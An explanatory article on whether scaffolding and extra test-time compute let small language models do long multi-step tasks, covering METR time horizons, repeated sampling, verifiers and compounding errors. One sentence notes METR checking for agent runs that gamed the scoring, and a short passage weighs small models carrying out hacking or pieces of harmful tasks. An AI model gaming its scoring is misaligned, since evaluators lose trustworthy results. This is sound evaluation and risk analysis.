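# Does scaffolding make small AI models capable of long multi-step tasks, or mainly of short checkable problems?

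## What exactly is in dispute?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. The strongest commercial models run in data centres. A small model, with up to about 40 billion parameters, runs on one consumer graphics card, and anyone who downloads it can use it without a provider watching. Very large models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also have downloadable weights, but they need far more hardware, so results from them apply to small models only by analogy.

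Developers can get more out of a small model without changing its weights by giving it more test-time compute, meaning computation spent while the model works on a task, or by improving its scaffold, the software around the model that builds prompts, runs tools, manages history and determines when work is finished (many papers from 2026 call this a harness). Inference-time amplification means any gain from either method. These gains are large in mathematics and competitive programming. Sceptics hold that little of this carries over to long tasks, so these methods add only limited danger. Defenders of small models reply that long tasks consist mostly of narrow pieces, which small models handle well.

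### One model, two jobs

Suppose someone gives a small model a problem from a programming contest. The problem statement fits on a page and contains everything the model needs. The model reasons in text and then writes a program, which either passes or fails the contest's tests.

Extra computation can make a single attempt longer or allow many separate attempts. In the first case, called serial compute, the model might reason for 30,000 words instead of 3,000, and each thought can build on the one before or correct it. In the second case, the model makes parallel attempts, each starting afresh from the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, called coverage or pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds one time in twenty reaches 92% coverage with fifty attempts, though real attempts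 tend to share the same misunderstandings, which lowers the figure. Coverage only measures whether a correct program is among the attempts, so a verifier, such as a test, a proof checker or a second model that scores answers, still has to pick it out. Contest problems usually come with sample tests that do part of this job.

Now the same person points the same model at a software repository and a bug report. The faulty code lies somewhere in several thousand files. The model can only write text, so the scaffold has to act for it, in a loop:

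1. The scaffold sends a prompt with the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools, such as searching, editing a file or running the tests.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for example a search for the name of a function.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the history.
4. The model reads the longer history and chooses its next step.
5. The loop stops when the model declares the repair finished, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

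A model in such a loop is an agent. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six parts: what the model can observe, how its context is managed, the control loop, the actions it can take, how state and files are stored, and verification.

Serial compute now means running more iterations of the loop or reasoning longer before each tool call. Parallel attempts mean repairing several fresh copies of the repository and choosing among the finished repairs. Both are now harder to use well. A wrong edit at step four stays on the disk and in the history, so step five starts from it. The repository's existing tests may not cover the reported bug, and if they don't, passing them proves little.

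### What makes a task long

A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and can't be split into independent pieces. This test comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated page of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR treats solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand parallel calls to a model, could share the work. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text can be divided in the same way. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

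Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, add a distinction that matters for small models, between a task's horizon (the number of decisions it requires) and a model's context length (the amount of text it can attend to at once). The two vary independently, since a scaffold can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may omit a detail that later matters.

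Researchers measure task length in two ways. Horizon length counts the steps that a model completes without error at a stated success rate. A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human expert. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write piecemeal. A task that takes a person several hours may therefore take an agent few steps, so a rising time horizon does not by itself show that a model has become better at completing long chains of steps without error.

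### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. These people know their field but not the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR then combines a model with a scaffold, tunes the pair on a small set of development tasks, and runs it six times on each test task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

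The last step fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time, the predicted chance of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

where $a$ reflects the agent's general strength and $b$ the steepness with which success falls as tasks lengthen. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)=0.5$, which works out as $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/b}$, so with $b=1$ it is a quarter as long.

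A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works unattended for two hours or has an even chance at every two-hour task. One GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Time-horizon estimates are not very reliable at the top of the range. When METR (2026) released the current version of the suite, 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. It now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Uncertainty about the human times has a larger effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic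 error as large as the ordinary variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

For weaker models the bottom of the range matters more. The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A small model could multiply its horizon and still be far from handling the harder tasks beyond 30 minutes.

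A time horizon also measures a model and its scaffold together. When METR moved to new evaluation software, two of the five models it compared on the old tasks scored significantly higher under the old software, and the estimate for OpenAI's o3 differed by about a fifth. The difference almost vanished on the enlarged task suite, so the effect was modest. But both scaffolds were competent general-purpose ones built by METR, so the comparison does not set an upper limit on how much a scaffold designed around a small model's weaknesses could add.

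### The sceptical reading, taken apart

The sceptical reading runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One disputed claim is that gains from inference-time amplification concentrate on short, checkable problems. It would count against this claim if a small model, with its weights unchanged and the same extra budget, gained about as much on long tasks as on contest problems. Shortness and checkability are also separate properties. A coding task in a repository with a thorough test suite can be long but easy to check, while grading a philosophical argument is short but hard to check. If small models gain on the coding task and not on the grading, the gains depend on checkability rather than length.

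Small models are not the only ones that struggle with uncheckable work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns public models in general. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A small model's failure on such a task is little evidence that size matters unless a large model does better.

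Sceptics also claim that compounding errors, weak planning and unreliable tool use keep small models far behind on long tasks. Compounding matters because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If a small model's success fell no faster with task length than a large model's when both had good scaffolds, that would count heavily against the claim. If a scaffold caught the mistakes and repaired the malformed tool calls but the small model still trailed badly, the sceptics would be right about the gap, but its cause would be something else, perhaps missing knowledge.

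The conclusion that small models add only limited danger also assumes that serious harm requires long tasks which nobody can split up or check. A short harmful task with a built-in way to check success would undermine that assumption. Breaking into a computer is the obvious candidate, because an exploit either gives access or does not, and an attacker can often try again. The assumption would also fail if a person or a larger model could plan a harmful task and have small models carry out the pieces. Either could happen even if sceptics are right about long tasks. Small models might also turn out to be good at long tasks and still add little danger, if attackers already have something better.

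### The case for small models

The best-known statement of the opposing position is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues count a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. They argue that such models are powerful enough for many of the calls an agent makes, and that they are cheaper and better suited to those calls than larger models. By their figures, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

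Their main argument is that prompts and tools confine a model to a small part of its abilities, and that most of an agent's subtasks are repetitive and limited in scope. A developer can log the model calls for these subtasks, group them by type and fine-tune a small model on each group. Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. They answer that agent systems break complex problems into subtasks too simple for the difference to matter, and that extra test-time compute can make a small model as reliable as a task requires. Sceptics doubt the claim about test-time compute for long tasks, and the paper presents it as a reasonable expectation without testing it experimentally.

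The paper also estimates what share of calls small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, a workflow tool, and 70% in Cradle, which operates graphical programs. These estimates are judgments about the agents' designs, not results of running small models in them. The calls left to large models involve architectural reasoning, adaptive planning, debugging, multi-step reasoning and handling unexpected errors, which are the abilities sceptics say small models lack.

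The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. If small models can handle 60% of the calls, but the rest include the plan that everything else depends on, an agent built only from small models may still finish almost no tasks. Belcak and colleagues recommend mixed systems that use small models by default and large ones sparingly. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so success with a fine-tuned model would not show what a scaffold can do alone.

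Belcak and his coauthors promised to publish the replies they received. By January 2026, NVIDIA's correspondence page had only one letter, which was friendly. Its writer pointed out that many people now see reasoning models as an alternative to orchestrated workflows. Belcak replied that small models can use reasoning too.

The stronger replies are experiments. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small models on four narrow jobs from inside an agent: approving shell commands, recalling relevant memories, deciding what to store and selecting a tool. The minimum standard for each job was based on a method that takes little compute and uses no language model. Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters met the standard in none of the 16 combinations of model and job. The 8-billion model wrongly approved 46% of the commands it should have escalated, while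 the standard allowed 16.7%. These results are evidence against the assumption that a narrow job is automatically easy. But the models ran as downloaded, with one fixed prompt and their reasoning mode switched off, so the experiment tested neither the fine-tuning that Belcak and colleagues recommend nor the extra compute they rely on.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to small models, from a working home-automation system. The best local model, Gemma4 26B (26 billion parameters in total, about 4 billion active at a time), showed no statistically significant difference from two hosted Claude models on four of five kinds of call, though some samples were small enough to hide a real difference. On the fifth kind, writing code, it scored 80% against their 94% and 100%. When the team tested the whole system,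 it handled 24 of 26 direct requests with only local models and 25 with only a hosted model. On 20 requests that needed a plan and new code, the all-local system handled 12 and the all-hosted one 15. Hosting only the planning and code-writing calls also gave 15. A difference of three requests is thin evidence, but both Belcak and the sceptics would expect a gap on this kind of work. None of these jobs was long in METR's sense.

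### Improving a model and closing a gap

People arguing about scaffolds often confuse how much a scaffold improves a small model with how much of the gap to a large model it closes. In an invented example, a small model completes 10% of a set of tasks with a basic scaffold and 30% with a better one, while a large model goes from 50% to 75% with the same change. The small model's score triples, but the gap grows from 40 points to 45. Someone who gives the better scaffold only to the small model would instead report that the gap had halved to 20 points.

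Whether a scaffold improves a small model and whether it closes the gap to a large one are separate questions. In Hu and Ramachandran's memory task, when a keyword search first cut the list of candidates to twenty, the 4-billion-parameter model's recall rose from 0.35 to 0.49, enough to beat the keyword search itself. This simple change of scaffold brought a real improvement, but the comparison was with the search, so it doesn't measure the gap to a large model. How much long-task ability comes from the model and how much from the harness is, according to Chen and colleagues, among the field's most consequential open measurement problems. Separating the two takes experiments that vary both.

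Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. A company choosing between a small model and a hosted one cares about the gap between them, and should measure it with each model using its best scaffold. The gap can be misleading in an assessment of danger. If a harmful task requires a certain level of skill, the risk from the small model depends on whether it reaches that level with its scaffold, regardless of how far ahead a large model is.

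## Why do small models gain so much on mathematics and competitive programming?

A language model picks each word partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can take different routes. A small model that fails a contest problem on one attempt may solve it on the next. If each attempt takes little compute and someone can recognise a correct one, repeated attempts are enough to produce large gains.

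### How repeated attempts add up

The coverage formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.05$, a hundred attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$, so coverage is about 99.4%. Solving for $k$ shows that 90% coverage takes 45 attempts at $p=5\%$ and about 2,300 at $p=0.1\%$. At $p=0$, coverage stays at zero however many attempts are made.

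The formula holds for one problem at a time. If a model has a 10% chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest, its average is 5%, but its coverage can never pass 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average into the formula always overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. They analysed logs in which Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, attempted each of 500 competition problems 256 times. The model's average success rate of about 27% would imply coverage of almost 100%, but actual coverage was 88%. On any single problem, though, the success rate barely changed between runs, so the attempts behaved like independent draws. If the model keeps repeating a misunderstanding on a problem, $p$ for that problem is low.

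*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made the effect widely known by drawing up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measuring coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Small models can also make more attempts with the same amount of computation. When computation was held equal, Llama-3-8B reached higher coverage than Llama-3-70B on MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

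### Turning coverage into an answer

Coverage alone doesn't make Pythia-160M trustworthy at mathematics. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses at a short answer, and a user without the answer key can't tell which of 10,000 answers to believe. Coverage turns directly into solved problems when there is a reliable verifier, but mostly doesn't otherwise. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B's attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from any method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

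The simplest such method is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. A correct answer can win with far less than half the votes, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In the logs that Bay and Yearick studied, voting got 45% of problems right, although the model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy levelled off after about 64 attempts. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make voting more likely to return that answer. Voting also needs answers that can be compared, so a plain vote doesn't work on programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

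Best-of-N uses a second model to score $N$ complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the scoring model earlier, on partial solutions. For example, the small model might write sixteen versions of the first step. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, the small model writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. This avoids the computation that best-of-N uses to finish solutions that went wrong early, but an inaccurate score can eliminate a good start.

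A longer chain of thought puts the extra computation into a single attempt, so there is no need to select among several answers. But the model must have learned to use the extra length, usually through training that rewards correct final answers.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) were early to ask how best to divide a fixed amount of computation among revision, separate attempts and search. They fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, to revise its own answers to MATH problems, and sorted the problems by how often the model solved them. Revision worked well on easy problems, where a first attempt is usually close, while hard ones needed more separate attempts or search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 attempts per problem used to measure difficulty. With the same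 total computation, the model could beat one about 14 times larger on problems it already solved some of the time, but extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems.

### A model with 1 billion parameters against one with 405 billion

The most quoted result comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* They paired models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with scoring models of 1.5 to 72 billion. They ran best-of-N and two forms of step-by-step search, mostly with budgets of 4 to 256 attempts, and looked for the best combination for each model. They tested on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and on the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition.

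With a compute budget of 512, Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2% on MATH-500, slightly above the 71.4% that Llama-3.1-405B scored with a single chain of thought. On AIME, the small model solved three problems (10%) and the large one solved seven (23.3%). The small model had solved five AIME problems with a smaller budget, so the extra computation did not help there.

Llama-3.2-3B beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both tests. By the team's count, it also used less computation to answer, $3.07\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations against $4.25\times10^{17}$. The team's estimate that small models cut total computation by a factor of 100 or more is based mainly on training computation, and leaves out the computation used to train the scorer.

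Weaker models gained more, as a selection of the MATH-500 results shows. The last column is worked out from the others.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Best strategy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 61% |
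| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 49% |

Liu and colleagues report the gain as a percentage of the starting score, which gives 154.6% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 9.5% for the 72-billion one. Much of that contrast comes from the difference in starting scores. The models remove similar shares of their errors, and small models gain more points mainly because they start with more errors. When both get the extra computation, the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models still narrows from 52 points to 15, though the large model also has few errors left to remove on this test.

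The 405-billion-parameter model made only one attempt at each problem, without a scorer. A few points of improvement would have put it back ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model.

These results also came from pairing small models with a large verifier, as *T1* (2025), a later study of small verifiers, notes. To reach 91.0%, Qwen2.5-7B needed a 72-billion-parameter verifier, which is not a small model in the sense used here. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier it reached 88.0%, keeping about four-fifths of the gain.

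### Which strategy suits which model

Later work found fewer general rules than Snell and colleagues had hoped for. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared strategies on eight open models, using AIME exams and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that longer reasoning helps only some models. Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its longer attempts and 22% of its shorter ones on hard problems, but its shorter attempts did better on easy problems. For QwQ-32B, which is the same size, longer attempts were as accurate as shorter ones on hard problems and less accurate on easy ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the two models differ because they were trained with different reinforcement learning methods.

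The final advice depends on the available computation and the model, not on the problem's difficulty. With plenty of computation, the recommended method is to take a majority vote over many attempts. With little, it is to return whichever attempt finishes first if the model does better with short reasoning, and otherwise to make one ordinary attempt. Widening beam search never improved results and often made them worse. On one 2025 exam, QwQ-32B scored 60.0% with beam search and 86.7% with majority voting.

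This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step search works best for small models, probably because the two teams used the same name for different procedures. In the later study, beam search kept the continuations that the model itself rated most probable, without the separate scorer used in the earlier one. Most likely, the earlier gains came from the scorer, and branching without it helps little.

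### Contest scores in 2026

Training has since improved what a small model can do in one attempt. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that averages 94.3% on AIME 2026. This matches DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, while SmolLM3, which is the same size as VibeThinker, scores 41.0%. Among other small models, Gemma 4 12B scores 77.5%, Qwen3.5-4B 84.0% and gpt-oss-20b 90.2%. On LiveCodeBench v6, a test built from programming contests, VibeThinker scores 80.2%, compared with 62.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and 85.5% for the very large GLM-5.

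Most of this gain comes from training, which changed the model's weights, rather than from inference-time amplification. The team started from an older 3-billion-parameter coding model, trained it on worked solutions from stronger models, and then rewarded it for answers that passed an automatic check. Checkable problems therefore help small models both during training, by supplying a training signal, and at inference, by letting a verifier choose among attempts.

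Xu and colleagues then added amplification, in which the model makes 32 attempts, extracts five key claims from each and tries to refute them. An attempt's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a single failed claim cuts the weight to $0.8^5\approx0.33$. The method picks the answer with the largest total weight. Without a large scorer, this raised the AIME 2026 score to 97.1%, and the score on HMMT 2025, a harder university-run competition, from 89.3% to 95.4%.

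On GPQA Diamond, which requires much scientific knowledge, the same procedure raised VibeThinker's score by only 2.7 points to 72.9%, far below Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9%. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning skill compresses into few parameters while factual knowledge does not. That would explain why small models do so well in contests, where each problem states nearly all the facts needed to solve it, but their results don't test the idea directly.

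*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts far more computation into each problem. In the largest setting, its 8-billion-parameter model makes 32 attempts, uses only their conclusions to make four new attempts, and then uses the conclusions of those four to make a final one. This scored 94.5% on HMMT 2025, against 75.4% for a single attempt by the starting model and 93.2% for GPT-5. It took about 1.8 million tokens per problem, while GPT-5 used 16,000 in a single attempt. Majority voting would not have matched this result, since with the starting model it scored 85.9% from 16 attempts and 84.7% from 256.

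The model had to learn to combine attempts. Hu and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems where fewer than 9 in 24 of the supplied conclusions were right, and on programming problems where fewer than 15 in 24 were, so that counting votes or picking a conclusion at random would not be enough. It became better at finding a correct answer even when every conclusion it read was wrong. Before this training, the procedure did not improve the model's LiveCodeBench score. Afterwards, the score rose from 70.6% to 78.2%, still below GPT-5's 83.5%.

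### Where the gains stop

Repeated attempts can't help where $p$ is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues ran eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on CodeContests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. On Apex, a collection of extremely hard competition problems, Hu and colleagues' starting model scored zero, and voting over 256 attempts did not raise its score. The full procedure reached 2.3%. GPT-5 scored only 1.0%, so the difficulty was not limited to small models.

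Verifiers make mistakes, and their mistakes hurt weak models most. Suppose a wrong attempt slips past the tests with probability $f$, and correct attempts always pass. Among the attempts that pass, the share that are really correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $f=2\%$, 98% of the answers that pass are correct for a model that is right half the time, compared with 34% for a model that is right 1% of the time. Further attempts add more passes in the same proportions. *VerifiAgent* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Stroebl and colleagues, which similarly found that returns diminish when a verifier is imperfect, especially when most of its errors are false passes. Tests can also reject correct solutions. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct.

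Scoring models are less dependable than tests. Liu and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. The small model answered 660 when guided by one scorer, which rated that final answer 0.81 out of 1 even though it contains a 6. It found the correct answer, 2220, when guided by another scorer. Search did worse than a plain vote when the scorers were poorly matched.

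Contamination is harder to measure. MATH has been public since 2021, and some of the scorers in Liu and colleagues' experiments had trained on problems from it. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared word sequences with the tests, but this filter can miss reworded problems. Their better evidence comes from eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, about two weeks before they published. VibeThinker passed all hidden tests on 123 of 128 first submissions, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Those problems had little time to leak into training, so VibeThinker's skill on short programming problems looks real.

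The shortness of these problems doesn't by itself explain gains this large. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025), repeated attempts improved Llama-3 8B's open-ended writing, which no test can verify, but a single attempt by the 70-billion-parameter version was still better.

### Software repair with tests

If checkability matters more than shortness, repeated attempts should also help on some longer tasks. Brown and colleagues found an early sign of this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, where each attempt was a complete agent run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek cost $10.80 in total and resolved 29.6%, while one attempt with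 Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and resolved 26.7%.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, so the result applies to small models only by analogy. The tasks were also fairly easy, since each requires changing only one file. The 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug seldom has a test that can confirm a fix, and must choose among long agent runs some other way. The benchmark's tests also gave inconsistent results for the same repair on 11.3% of the issues, although excluding those issues led to similar findings.

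Hu and colleagues offer a rare comparison of a small model's gains across tasks. In their smallest setting, where a final attempt reads the conclusions of four others, the score rose by 12.7 points on HMMT, 5.2 on LiveCodeBench and 4.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports that human reviewers have checked. The SWE-bench score went from 29.8% to 34.0%, which removed 6% of the failures, compared with about half on HMMT. The model had no special training for software repair, and the team did not try the larger settings on SWE-bench, so the result doesn't show how much additional attempts could raise that score.

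## Do small errors at each step doom small models on long tasks?

In a long task, one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything after it, whereas a failed attempt at a contest problem wastes only the computation it used. Sceptics argue that small models make slightly more mistakes per step than large ones, and that over hundreds of steps this difference decides whether the task succeeds.

### The compounding formula

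Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes two steps without error with probability $p\times p$, and $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The horizon length at success rate $s$ is the number of steps at which $p^t$ has fallen to $s$. Taking logarithms of $p^t=s$ gives $t\ln p=\ln s$, so

$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

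The table rounds each horizon up to a whole step.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 3 steps | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 23 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 224 steps | 99% | 90% |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

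A slight lead on short tests can therefore become a large lead on long tasks. Suppose a small model gets 98% of single steps right and a large model 99.5%. A short test would show a gap of 1.5 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But the small model's 50% horizon is 35 steps and the large model's is 139, and on a task of 100 steps they succeed 13% and 61% of the time. A scaffold that raised the small model's step accuracy from 98% to 99.5% would likewise quadruple its horizon.

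The formula assumes, first, that accuracy stays constant from step to step, with errors independent of each other, and second, that the model never corrects itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that tiny gains on short benchmarks can hide rapid growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. They also tested the first assumption and found that it did not hold.

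### A long task with nothing to plan

Their experiment tests execution alone by giving the model a finished plan and all the knowledge it needs for a long task. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that pairs each of 100 five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. The plan is a series of these words, given one per turn. On each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

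The team ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would give a horizon of 15 turns, so nearly perfect accuracy on the first step was a poor predictor of accuracy on later steps.

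Larger models lasted much longer, although most of the models did about equally well on the first step. This is the clearest evidence for the sceptics' view that size matters on long tasks even when the individual steps are easy. Models did lookups and additions almost perfectly when the team tested each separately, but made errors when they had to carry a total from one turn to the next while also looking things up. Some errors were only in format, such as Qwen3-8B often writing its working inside the answer.

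The team took a majority vote over several parallel answers from Gemma 3 12B on every turn, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would need, but this helped only marginally. With voting, the model was still less reliable than a larger model answering directly, and far less reliable than when it used a chain of thought. This result is for one model on one task, and MAKER, a later system that votes on each step of a puzzle, did much better.

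### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing context or their own earlier errors were confusing the models. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, which must be an effect of length. Larger models suffered less from this, and models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly at all. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Larger size did not prevent this self-conditioning, and even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 got worse. A plausible cause is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another error is a likely continuation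 of a text full of errors.

Turning on reasoning mode removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. The cause could be the reinforcement learning used to train this mode, or the fact that the chat software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove self-conditioning in Gemma 3, and telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. Even with reasoning on, larger models lasted longer than smaller ones when they received ten words per turn.

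In a separate test, the team measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. These scores date from 2025, and both models are now several generations old.

The task is also artificial. One line of code can keep a running total, so a scaffold that stored the total outside the model would remove the main source of error. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in failed runs on more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that self-conditioning seemed to cause about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). They judged these cases by hand, and an agent can repeat itself for other reasons.

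Later work found the same kind of harm on other tasks and cast doubt on thinking as a general cure. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem. On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 56% to 31%, Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41% and gpt-oss-20b's from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 stayed at about 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. This result probably differs from the running-sum result because earlier turns there held only short answers, while a full draft contains reasoning that the model can follow.

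The smallest models may be the most vulnerable to their own earlier errors. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested agents with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters just after a tool call had failed. When the history included the failed call and its error message, the probability that an agent would choose the same call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact wording of the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the harm. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters wrote better programs when they started afresh than when they saw their own failed attempt. At 7 billion parameters, the two approaches worked about equally well.

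Deleting mistakes from the history helped with the running sum, where models lasted longer if they saw only the most recent turns. But a real agent's mistake also changes a file or a database. Deleting the record leaves that change in place and gives the agent less reason to go back and repair it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had stored a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the new agent got 66% of its next targets right, against 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history to show the correct value as already stored, although the wrong one was still there, lowered the figure from 50% to 44%.

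### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The compounding formula counts steps, while METR's time horizons count human working time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected the two by proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

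$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

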